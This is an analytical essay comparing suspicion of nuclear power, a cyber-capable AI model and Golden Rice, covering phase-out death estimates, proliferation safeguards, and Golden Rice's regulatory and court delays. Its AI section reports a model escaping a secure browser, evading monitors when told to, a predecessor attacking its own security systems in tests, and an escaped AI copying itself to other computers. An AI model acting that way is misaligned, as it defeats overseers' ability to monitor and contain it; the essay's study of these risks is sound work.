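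Germany is the clearest case. In autumn 2010, its parliament extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident, the government ordered the oldest offline, and eight never ran again. The reactors and their costs had not changed, and Germany has no tsunamis of the kind that struck Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power station records to train a model that predicts how each station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

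In the version published in 2022, they put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The often-quoted figures of $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year come from an earlier draft. They concluded that the closures could be worth it only if people greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. A critic could answer that the phase-out created political support for wind and solar power, whose growth the model takes as given. If Germany would have built fewer wind turbines with its reactors still running, the cost is lower than they estimated.

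### Deaths per terawatt-hour

A one-gigawatt reactor that runs for 90% of the year produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours (1 gigawatt × 0.9 × 8,760 hours). Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal kills 24.6 people per terawatt-hour, gas 2.8, wind 0.04 and nuclear power 0.03, counting both accidents and air pollution. Subtracting nuclear power's death rate from that of each alternative and multiplying by the reactor's output gives roughly how many deaths a year result from not having the reactor.

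| Replacement | Difference in deaths per terawatt-hour | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.57 | About 194 |
| Gas | 2.77 | About 22 |
| Wind | 0.01 | About 0.1 |

Over 40 years, replacing the reactor with coal would kill about 7,700 people. The coal figure comes from European plants of around 2000, so it is too high for a modern plant with good filters and too low for a dirty one near a large city. The difference in deaths between wind and nuclear power is too small to be meaningful. But wind was hardly an option in 1980, while a utility that drops a reactor today might well replace it with wind, batteries and some gas.

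The nuclear figure assumes only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours worldwide, so using Greenpeace's estimate of about 93,000 Chernobyl deaths would raise the figure by nearly one death per terawatt-hour. Even then, replacing the reactor with coal would add about 186 deaths a year, while replacing it with wind would prevent seven or eight.

This also complicates the claim that reactors simply lost to cheaper coal. If each death is valued at $10 million, which is within the range US agencies use, 194 deaths cost $1.9 billion a year, or about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owners of coal plants did not pay this cost. A utility that didn't need more capacity could therefore be right to cancel a reactor on financial grounds even though finishing it would have been good for the public. Because a finished reactor has low fuel costs, it would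 have let existing coal plants burn less coal.

In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists then at NASA, applied the same method to the whole world. They estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels, mainly coal, and had caused about 4,900. The death rate they used for coal could be too high or too low by a factor of four. Their estimate covers only the reactors that people built, so it doesn't directly measure how many deaths additional reactors could have prevented.

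Estimates for the reactors that were never built are much more speculative. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that the Three Mile Island accident's effect on the industry led to 2.3 million avoidable premature deaths and 55 billion tons of avoidable carbon dioxide emissions. Much of that loss would probably have happened anyway, because reactor orders had already slumped before the accident. In the journal version of *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) calculates that up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide could have been prevented if the falling costs and rapid growth of the 1960s had continued. But the early demonstration reactors were tiny, and manufacturers sold many of the next ones at a loss, so neither group is a sound basis for projecting costs over half a century.

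A more cautious estimate starts from the 124 cancelled American orders. Suppose that fear was decisive for a quarter of them, 31 reactors of one gigawatt each, and that each would have replaced coal for 40 years. The loss is then about 240,000 lives. American reactors ran at less than 60% of capacity in the early 1980s and did not reach 90% until 2002, and assuming an average of 75% reduces the estimate to about 200,000. If gas had also replaced half of the coal over that period, it would fall to around 110,000. The estimate depends most on the assumption that fear was decisive for a quarter of the cancellations, which no study has established. At 5%, the 110,000 would fall to a little over 20,000, still more than most estimates of the eventual death toll from Chernobyl.

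## Whether the weapons link justified suspicion

If building more reactors had given more countries nuclear weapons, the deaths from coal would be a weak argument for building them. The Hiroshima bomb alone killed roughly 100,000 people, so even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the benefits of much cleaner air. Whether this danger justified suspicion of the whole nuclear industry depends on which parts of it help a country make a weapon.

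### Fuel plants and reactors

An enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant that lost none of those seven would have to remove about 825 other atoms to reach 4% uranium-235, a typical level for reactor fuel, but only about 167 more to reach the 90% used in bombs. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but by the industry's usual measure of effort, about three-quarters of the work of making bomb material is still done by the time the uranium reaches 4%. A plant big enough to fuel one large reactor could instead make enough material for about 20 bombs a year.

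The other route to a weapon uses the plutonium that forms in reactors. It stays inside used fuel that is radioactive enough to kill anyone who handles it without shielding. Extracting the plutonium requires a reprocessing plant, which chops up the fuel and dissolves it in acid. Such plants also have a civilian use, because the plutonium can go into new fuel.

A country that has a power reactor but no enrichment or reprocessing plant cannot use the reactor to make a weapon, and most countries with reactors can buy their fuel abroad. In 2017, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. But the separation between nuclear power and weapons depends on what else a country builds. France deliberately chose early reactors that could produce both electricity and plutonium for bombs.

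Some newer reactor designs also use fuel that is closer to bomb material. They need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, known as HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium). Enriching natural uranium to 90% means removing about 992 of every 1,000 atoms, and about 965 of those have already been removed at 20%. In 2024 Scott Kemp and four colleagues argued in *Science* that a tonne or less of HALEU could make a bomb without further enrichment, and suggested limiting enrichment to 10% to 12%. There is no public record of such a bomb, which would be very heavy. Still, someone who accepts ordinary reactors could reasonably want much stricter security for this fuel.

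### What inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects civilian plants to check that nobody has diverted their material to weapons. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) lists the main steps in these checks, called safeguards: the agency collects accounts of a country's nuclear material, examines the design of each plant, and visits to verify what the government has declared.

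Power reactors are fairly easy to check because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies and monitor them with seals and cameras. Plants that handle uranium as a gas or plutonium in solution are harder to check. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, inspectors might not be able to tell whether 80 kilograms were missing. That is enough for ten bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's planning figure of eight kilograms each. Inspectors are also much better at checking declared plants than at finding secret ones.

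Iran shows what happens when inspectors lose access. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

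The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the agency also cannot verify the location or state of 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. Yet Iran had let inspectors visit its Bushehr power station twice in the previous three months.

None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Iran says its aims are peaceful and that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the agency's board on 19 November, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Even without proof of a bomb, a government has far more reason to worry about a missing stock of uranium enriched to 60% than about a power station where inspectors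 can count the fuel.

### India's bomb and a civilian reactor

In May 1974 India tested its first nuclear device and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor that Canada had agreed in 1955 to build. The United States supplied heavy water and half of the first fuel, and India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), a think tank.

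India's nuclear test showed that a promise of peaceful use gave little assurance without inspections. The test is weaker evidence against power stations, because CIRUS produced no electricity and India extracted the plutonium at a separate reprocessing plant. But India had used its plans for nuclear electricity to justify such plants, so the weapons work and the power programme were not entirely separate.

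In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. Even training scientists raised the odds. He concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

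In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, studied power reactors instead. He counted 28 countries that had built, begun or inherited power reactors and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 that pursued one after 1954, only Argentina already had a working power reactor, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a weapon at all. Miller also compared how often countries with and without reactors started weapons programmes. The number of programmes in this table is calculated from his percentages.

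| Situation, 1954–2000 | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Including reactors under construction reverses the result, but the higher rate is based on four cases. One of them is Iran, which had stopped work on its reactor by the time it began its weapons programme. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, countries with reactors finished or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 15 programmes to study, he could also have missed a real effect of moderate size.

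Fuhrmann and Miller differ mainly because they counted different things. Fuhrmann's agreements cover research reactors and training, and more than 20 countries in his data signed agreements about nuclear power without ever starting a power reactor. CIRUS, a research reactor, belongs in Fuhrmann's count but not in Miller's. Some of the correlation Fuhrmann found may also arise because governments that already want a bomb seek civilian help.

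Both findings could be right. Training and a research reactor give a government skills useful for building a bomb, while a large power programme attracts spies and inspectors and makes the country dependent on foreign suppliers. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking a bomb. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time if the country had a power reactor finished or under construction, and 52% of the time if it did not. But their assessments of countries with reactors were not much more accurate overall, because they overestimated those countries' programmes far more often.

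At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands about their nuclear programme, because reactors would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the imported fuel. Iraq, by contrast, had no power reactors. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1983 that an Iraqi bomb would depend on getting a reactor from abroad, but Iraq went on to pursue enrichment largely unnoticed.

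These restraints can fail. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had power programmes, and in each case sanctions were absent, ineffective or soon waived. Miller found that power programmes have an overall effect close to zero on the likelihood of a weapons programme. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, is therefore right to object when some supporters of nuclear power cite him as proof that reactors reduce that likelihood.

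Miller also thinks suspicion helped keep the effect small. Officials had feared since the 1940s that reactors would spread the bomb, so they demanded inspections and attached conditions to exports. After India's test, supplier countries formed a group to coordinate those conditions. The small effect is therefore poor evidence that the fear was foolish. Suspicion led officials to inspect reactors and control fuel plants, but it gave no one a good reason to oppose power stations in countries that already had the bomb. Miller even wants the United States to export more reactors, because a supplier can threaten to cut off supplies.

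### One model for repair and attack

A model that finds software flaws has a closer link to weapons than a power reactor does. For example, a program might fail to check the length of an incoming message, so that an overlong one overwrites part of the computer's memory and lets the sender take control. An owner who wants to repair this flaw and a thief who wants to use it both have to find it first. The thief then needs a working attack, called an exploit, but defenders often write one too, to find out how serious a flaw is.

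On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a secure web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In another, it used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI began reporting these to the software's maintainers, who could repair them, but an attacker could have exploited the same flaws.

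OpenAI released the model more widely two days later but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, planning to give other defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and announcing that a model is powerful may attract customers as well as criticism.

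### Separating, measuring, inspecting and withdrawing

A country can run reactors without owning an enrichment plant, but OpenAI cannot remove Astra's ability to attack computer systems and keep its ability to repair them. Instead, it limits which users Astra helps and with which requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also runs filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the true figure should be lower. Even so, refusals are a much weaker barrier to misuse than the lack of an enrichment plant.

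AI abilities are also harder to measure exactly than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and determine how much of it is uranium-235. OpenAI's threshold depends on words such as "many" and "hardened", and it is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Astra scored 100% on one public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Abilities can also change quickly. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's models solved 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% that November.

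AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", ran most of the tests and decided what to release, although it also used outside testers. In one respect, a company can inspect its own service more closely than the IAEA can inspect a reactor, because it can monitor every request to a model on its computers. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers instructed it to. Nobody can monitor a model this way once its developer has published the files for download.

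AI is easier to withdraw than nuclear technology as long as the developer keeps those files to itself. OpenAI could shut off Astra within minutes, while a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. But if someone steals or publishes the files, no one can recall every copy. Similarly, a nuclear supplier that cuts off fuel cannot take back knowledge of how to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

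On these four points, suspicion of nuclear technology should fall mainly on enrichment, reprocessing and highly enriched fuel. It can reasonably extend to a country's whole programme when inspectors cannot see those parts, as in Iran now, or when a government has designed its power reactors to make plutonium for bombs, as France did. Suspicion of a whole general-purpose model is easier to defend, because the same ability makes the model both useful and dangerous. This applies to models that can find serious flaws or do something as dangerous, and especially to copies that no one monitors. A program that only reads mammograms has no such ability, and neither does a chatbot too weak to find the flaw in the message program.

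### Loss of control

People who want to ban superintelligence could accept all of this and say that it does not address their main fear, which is a system that acts against everyone's wishes, including its developer's. This could happen without a malicious user and without anyone diverting the system from peaceful to military use.

OpenAI treats the two dangers separately in its plans for Astra. Restricting the strongest functions to vetted testers keeps criminals from using them, but a model could also take harmful actions during training, before it has any customers. OpenAI therefore tested whether its models would attack the security systems around them when given very hard tasks. Without its usual safeguards, the previous model tried in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that can evade monitors is harder to judge from tests.

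The history of nuclear safeguards offers little guidance on the danger of losing control of an AI system. Taiwan's officials gave way because they wanted electricity, and inspectors can count fuel rods because the rods stay where people put them. An AI system that had escaped human control might copy itself to other computers before anyone noticed. Neither the success of nuclear safeguards nor the possibility of misusing Astra therefore shows whether people could control a superintelligence.

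The dangers of misuse and loss of control overlap, because a system that can break into well-protected computers would also be harder to contain. But they call for different limits. If misuse were the only worry, a powerful model might be acceptable for a trusted hospital or software company to use. An owner's good intentions are not enough to prevent loss of control, so limits meant to prevent it have to depend on how capable the system is and how much it can do without human approval.

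## Why Golden Rice was delayed and what was lost

Golden Rice was not ready to plant for most of the two decades in which its opponents are accused of keeping this cheap source of vitamin A from poor children. The accusation comes from those who say that fear condemns useful technologies. Golden Rice should be an easier case for them than nuclear power, because it has nothing like nuclear power's link to a deadly weapon.

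### Vitamin A and the yellow grain

The body needs vitamin A to make the pigment that lets the eye see in dim light, and to maintain the surface of the eye and the lining of the gut and lungs. Children who get too little vitamin A lose their night vision first. In severe cases the cornea dries out and ulcerates, which can blind a child within days. Deficient children are also more likely to die of measles and diarrhoea.

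According to World Health Organization data cited by TRT World, vitamin A deficiency causes up to 500,000 cases of childhood blindness a year, and half of these children die within 12 months. That estimate dates from the 1990s, and the problem has since shrunk. Gretchen Stevens and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the deficiency killed about 106,000 young children in 2013. In the Philippines, the deficiency affects more than 15% of children under six, according to PhilRice (2024).

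Meat, eggs and milk contain vitamin A itself, while plants supply beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the white part of the grain that remains after milling. That part does contain the starting molecule, geranylgeranyl diphosphate. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who led the work in Switzerland and Germany, added genes for two enzymes that carry out the missing steps. The first joins two of the starting molecules to make colourless phytoene. The second, from a bacterium, turns phytoene into lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, and the grain's own enzymes turn lycopene into beta-carotene.

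The prototype that they and their colleagues published in 2000 used a daffodil gene for the first enzyme, and its grain contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene and related pigments per gram. In 2005 scientists at the agrochemical company Syngenta reported that a maize gene worked much better. The grain of their best plants contained 37 micrograms of these pigments per gram, about 31 of them beta-carotene.

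How much the beta-carotene in Golden Rice helps a child depends on how efficiently the body converts it to vitamin A. Nutritionists usually assume that 12 micrograms of beta-carotene from a mixed diet yield one microgram of vitamin A. In 2009 Guangwen Tang and colleagues fed Golden Rice to five American adults and found that it took only 3.8 micrograms. The table applies both ratios to a child aged one to three who eats 100 grams of rice a day, weighed uncooked. It assumes the child needs 210 micrograms of vitamin A a day, the American estimate of the average requirement at that age.

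| Beta-carotene per gram of rice | Share of need at 12 to 1 | Share of need at 3.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 micrograms (2000 prototype, counting all its pigment as beta-carotene) | 6% | 20% |
| 4 micrograms (illustrative) | 16% | 50% |
| 31 micrograms (best plants of 2005) | 123% | 388% |

In 2001 Greenpeace calculated that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. That figure was roughly right for the prototype, assuming a 12-to-1 conversion ratio of beta-carotene to vitamin A, but it did not apply to the 2005 version.

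Golden Rice grown in fields contains much less beta-carotene than the best plants of 2005. In 2021 Mallikarjuna Swamy and colleagues at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) reported that their best lines could supply 30% to 50% of the average vitamin A requirement. Beta-carotene also breaks down in storage, so a family that eats its rice many months after the harvest will get less vitamin A than the table suggests. Opponents cited an Indian study of this loss in a letter and said farmers would have to vacuum-pack their unmilled rice, according to a 2024 ruling by the Philippine Court of Appeals.

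### Twenty years of delays

| Period | What held up the rice | Did opposition to GM crops cause the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| January–May 2000 | Patents on the methods | No |
| 2000–2005 | Too little beta-carotene in the grain | No |
| 2005 to about 2014 | Choosing and testing one line for regulators | Partly, if opposition made the rules stricter |
| About 2013–2017 | Poor yields in the chosen line; switch to another | Mostly not |
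| August 2013 | Protesters destroy a trial plot | Yes, but the delay was small |
| December 2015–2016 | Supreme Court halts new applications for GM crops | Yes, for some months |
| February 2017–July 2021 | Philippine regulators review the rice | Partly |
| April 2024 onwards | Court of Appeals revokes the permit | Yes, together with officials' mistakes |

Patents caused the shortest delay. In May 2000, four months after they published the prototype, Potrykus and Beyer announced the royalty-free deal for poor farmers, made with a company that soon became part of Syngenta.

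Potrykus blames regulation for most of the delay, and complained in *Nature* in 2010 that people were dying because of the rules for GM crops. Regulators approve one "event" at a time, meaning one insertion of new DNA at one place in the plant's genome. Two plants with the same added genes in different places count as different events, so each needs its own set of tests. Developers without much money therefore have to pick one event early and spend years on it, whereas a conventional breeder can plant hundreds of lines in open fields and discard the bad ones.

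The developers picked an event called GR2R, but in 2014 IRRI announced that GR2R yielded less than varieties farmers already liked. Indian breeders who had crossed it into a popular local rice got stunted plants with pale leaves. Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues reported in 2017 that the new DNA had landed in a rice gene that helps move a growth hormone around the plant. IRRI and PhilRice switched to another event, GR2E, and had to redo much of the work.

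Bad luck caused the fault in GR2R, but rules that required separate approval for each genetic insertion made it more expensive to fix. But regulation is unlikely to explain the whole delay, because the Philippines approved a GM maize as early as 2002. The maize came from a large company that could afford the tests and expected to profit from the seed.

The protesters who tore up a trial plot in Camarines Sur province in August 2013 destroyed plants of the GR2R event. Breeders gave up on that event within about a year, so the attack can't have delayed the crop by much. It may have scared off funders or other researchers, but nobody has measured that.

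The researchers caused another setback themselves. In 2008 Tang's team fed Golden Rice to about two dozen children in Hunan province in China, and in 2012 reported that it was nearly as good a source of vitamin A as capsules of beta-carotene in oil. Chinese officials then found that the team had not properly told the parents the rice was genetically modified. Tufts University, Tang's employer, found no problem with the data or the children's health but confirmed that the study had broken ethical rules, and the journal retracted it in 2015. Regulators did not need the trial to approve the rice, so the retraction probably caused little delay. But it removed the best direct evidence that the rice worked in children, and the ethical breach gave parents good reason to distrust the people promoting it.

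A lawsuit over Bt eggplant, which makes a bacterial protein that kills a common insect pest, also affected Golden Rice. The case reached the Philippine Supreme Court, which in December 2015 struck down the country's rules for GM crops and temporarily halted new applications for all of them. Officials wrote new rules in 2016, and in July of that year the court set aside its decision because the eggplant trials had already ended.

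PhilRice applied to test GR2E in February 2017. It got a field trial permit in May 2019, approval as food that December and permission for commercial planting in July 2021. According to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), a blog post from ISAAA, a nonprofit that promotes GM crops, a standard evaluation in the Philippines takes 35 to 40 working days. PhilRice waited 27 months just for permission to start the trial, so the growing season the trial needed doesn't explain the wait, and neither do the older rules under which it applied. During that time, opponents demanded hearings, and the government's anti-poverty commission held meetings with them. PhilRice points out that the foreign food-safety agencies had all finished by May 2018, though they only had to decide whether people could eat the rice.

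Planting started small even with a permit. DA Ilocos, a regional office of the Department of Agriculture, describes 120 kilograms of seed for six growers on three hectares in Pangasinan province. It says the rice was not yet a commercial crop and was going to local governments in areas with many malnourished children. In September 2022, members of the provincial board of Ilocos Norte backed expanding production there, according to the Philippine Information Agency's *Ilocos Norte supports ‘golden rice’ production* (2022).

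It is less clear how well the rice now grows. Swamy and colleagues found that GR2E lines yielded as much as the ordinary varieties they came from, but the trials were confined and run by the crop's developers. In July 2026, ISAAA mistakenly reported a large Golden Rice harvest. PhilRice's *Healthier rice posts high yield in Ilocos Norte* identifies the crop as Zinc Rice 2, a different variety. The farmer got 8.14 tonnes per hectare, twice the national average, but he usually gets 7 to 10 tonnes from other kinds of rice.

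### The writ of kalikasan

In October 2022, MASIPAG, Greenpeace and 12 other petitioners asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan against Golden Rice and Bt eggplant. The writ, named after the Filipino word for nature, is a court order that protects the constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". Petitioners must show that someone's unlawful act or omission violates or threatens this right, and that the damage could affect people in at least two cities or provinces. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence.

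The appeal judges relied partly on the precautionary principle. Under the country's rules for environmental cases, the principle applies when a harm is uncertain, possibly serious and possibly irreversible. Bautista reports in *CA stops GMO production* that the judges found all three conditions met because experts had reached "no consensus" on whether the crops were safe. The judges put the burden of evidence on the crops' developers because they were the ones who wanted to change the status quo.

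Developers can rarely pass such a test, because opponents need only find a few qualified people who disagree. The three conditions also cover only the harm a crop might do, not the harm of going without it. The rules do require a threat to be scientifically plausible, which should have led the judges to assess each crop separately. Bt eggplant makes an insecticide, while Golden Rice makes a pigment that people already eat in carrots, so evidence that the eggplant poses a plausible threat does not show that the rice does. The judges nevertheless described the danger from both crops in the same sentence.

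Their criticism of the regulators was better founded. Officials' statements at the hearings showed that they did no independent monitoring of GM crops and waited for developers or the public to report problems. Planting permits no longer expired, and officials had no concrete way to track where the seed went.

The Philippine Court of Appeals also found a mistake in the paperwork. An applicant for a field trial needs the endorsement of a five-member safety committee that includes a local elected official. The committee for the trial in Isabela province had no member serving in that role when PhilRice applied in 2017. PhilRice asked to add one on 28 May 2019, eight days after it got the field trial permit. The regulators replied that one member, Beatriz Acob, had been an elected village councillor at the time. The court refused to count her because she had signed as president of a federation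 of rural clubs. It therefore held that the field trial permit and the planting permit that depended on it were invalid.

A judge with no opinion about GM food could have reached the same conclusion, so stigma alone doesn't explain the ruling. But the judges refused to excuse the mistake because the crops might be dangerous, writing, "We cannot afford to be lenient." In another kind of case, a court might have accepted that Acob was both a councillor and a club president.

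The two grounds also have different remedies. PhilRice could fix the mistake in the paperwork by repeating the trial with a proper committee. Satisfying the court's demand for "proof of safety" would be much harder, because the court did not specify what would count as proof.

The April 2024 ruling went well beyond the two crops. One clause stopped all new applications to test, grow, import or eat any GM organism until regulators had improved their monitoring. Within weeks MASIPAG and Greenpeace asked the court to change it, because Filipino farmers feed their animals imported GM maize and soya. The court removed the clause in August 2024, saying other developers and importers had not had a chance to be heard, according to the Inquirer's *CA*. It kept the ban on Golden Rice and Bt eggplant. The clause is an unusually clear example of overbroad treatment, because even the groups that had brought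 the case thought it went too far.

PhilRice's appeal had reached the Supreme Court by that November, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* (2024). The court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to a US government report described in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The court does not appear to have ruled since, and government projects to distribute the rice have stopped.

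Industry involvement in events for judges has not made it easier for opponents to trust the outcome. In September 2025 ISAAA and the seed company Bayer held a workshop on GM crops for judges and others. A year later ISAAA and CropLife Philippines, an industry association, held a two-day event that included representatives of both courts. Judges may well need to learn some biology, but MASIPAG could reasonably ask why seed companies should help teach it.

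### Crops that got through

Several GM crops made progress after the ruling, so Filipino officials and judges had not rejected genetic engineering as such. By February 2025, farmers were growing GM maize on 741,000 hectares, according to the same US report, and the country had approved 225 GM events for food, feed, processing or planting.

The best comparison with Golden Rice is HIZ039, PhilRice's rice with extra iron and zinc. According to ISAAA's *HIZ039*, one added gene, from rice, helps the plant move iron and zinc into the grain, and another, from a crab apple, makes a protein that stores iron. PhilRice intends the rice to meet 30% to 50% of the iron and zinc needs of young children and of pregnant or breastfeeding women, according to its information sheet, as reported in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*.

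Regulators approved HIZ039 for commercial planting in April 2026, two years after the court stopped Golden Rice. Both are genetically engineered rices from the same public institute, meant for malnourished families. The approval is good evidence that a general fear of GM food does not block every such crop in the Philippines. It is weaker evidence that people will get to eat HIZ039, which still has to go through varietal registration. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend it, and Golden Rice lost its own permit after a court challenge.

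Bangladesh's record is also mixed. Its rice research institute applied for approval of Golden Rice in 2017, and there is no public sign that the government has granted it. Yet in 2013 the same government approved Bt eggplant, the vegetable that the Philippine court blocked, so it does not object to all GM crops. A randomized trial among Bangladeshi farmers later found that Bt eggplant raised yields by about half and reduced pesticide use. Fewer people may have pressed for Golden Rice because extra vitamin A in a child is not visible in the way that healthier eggplants are to farmers.

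### Counting the lost years

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman produced the best-known estimate of the harm. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) estimates that India lost about 1.4 million life years over the previous decade because of the delay.

"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" estimates the opponents' power from the delay in approval rather than from evidence about what they did. It assumes that Golden Rice had been available since the early 2000s and that a government weighing costs and benefits would have approved it unless it thought the costs were very high. The model allows the government to wait for better information before making a decision it could not easily reverse. To justify waiting, the perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year, which is the paper's measure of the opponents' power.

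In 2006, Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that India lost about 2.3 million healthy life years annually to vitamin A deficiency, and that Golden Rice could prevent between 9% and 59% of this loss. Even 9% is about 200,000 a year, more than the 140,000 a year that Wesseler and Zilberman's total implies, so the size of the health benefit is not the main weakness of their estimate.

This argument wrongly assumes that the rice was available. In the early 2000s, Golden Rice was a laboratory plant with very little beta-carotene. By the end of the study period, Indian breeders were still working with the event that stunted their plants. The Indian government had no finished variety to approve, so its failure to approve one is not evidence of how it weighed the costs. Opponents could be responsible for part of the 1.4 million only if they had slowed the research itself, for example by making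 regulation stricter.

Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who blamed poor harvests for the delay, also doubted the benefits. They pointed out in 2016 that nobody knew whether badly undernourished children could convert the beta-carotene into vitamin A, since the body needs some fat to absorb it. They also wanted more research on how much beta-carotene survives storage and traditional cooking. These doubts are reasonable, and the retraction of the Chinese study made them harder to settle. But they are reasons to test the rice in more children, which the 2024 ruling makes difficult in the Philippines, the country that was closest to adopting it.

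The loss also depends on what other sources of vitamin A children have. Health workers in many countries give young children a high-dose vitamin A capsule twice a year, usually for a dollar or two per child. In the Philippines, which also fortifies some foods, the share of preschool children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, long before anyone could plant Golden Rice. It then rose to about 20% in 2013. Capsules have to be delivered again every year, whereas farmers can replant Golden Rice from seed they saved from the last harvest.

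Trials of vitamin A capsules allow a rough estimate of how many deaths Golden Rice could prevent. A 2022 Cochrane review combined the trial results and found that the capsules reduced child deaths by about 12%. In the largest trial, which included a million children in northern India, the reduction was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Suppose that Golden Rice would by now have reached 100,000 vitamin A-deficient Filipino children, that 2 in every 1,000 would otherwise die each year, and that the rice worked as well as the capsules. It would then prevent about 24 deaths a year, or 8 using the Indian result. If it reached a million children, the figures would be 240 and 80.

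These numbers are invented except for the trial results, and children who already receive capsules would gain less. They still suggest that the court ruling has so far caused far fewer deaths than the famous estimates imply, because so little of the rice had been planted. The loss could grow if the ban lasts and other countries copy it. PhilRice claims the rice could double the vitamin A intake of children in the poorest 40% of families, but those families would have to be able to get it.

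### Opposition that ignores the benefits

Some people would reject Golden Rice even if it saved all of those children. In a survey of American adults published in 2016 by the psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, 64% opposed genetic modification of food. Most of these opponents, 45% of the whole sample, agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits, a view the researchers called absolute moral opposition. These absolute opponents reported more disgust than other respondents at the thought of someone eating GM food, and disgust predicted support for restrictions even after the researchers allowed for how risky and useful people thought the food was.

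The survey answers may overstate how many Americans are absolutely opposed to GM food, since it is easy to tick a box. Taken literally, they mean that GM food is close to a taboo for nearly half of Americans and that no safety test would change their minds. But Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2020 that many apparent absolutists are still thinking about consequences. Someone who believes that GM food is dangerous may not accept the question's premise that the risks could be small, and may just be expressing strong disapproval. Americans also eat a great deal of GM maize and soya in processed food, and few people object to GM insulin, so the opposition does not extend to everything made with the technology.

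The American survey also does not show what Filipinos think. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a study of 333 Filipino adults, in which reliable information and confidence that shops would stock the rice were the strongest predictors of wanting to eat it. Whether shops stock the rice should not matter to absolute opponents. The sample was small, though, and participants were describing what they would do with a product they could not buy.

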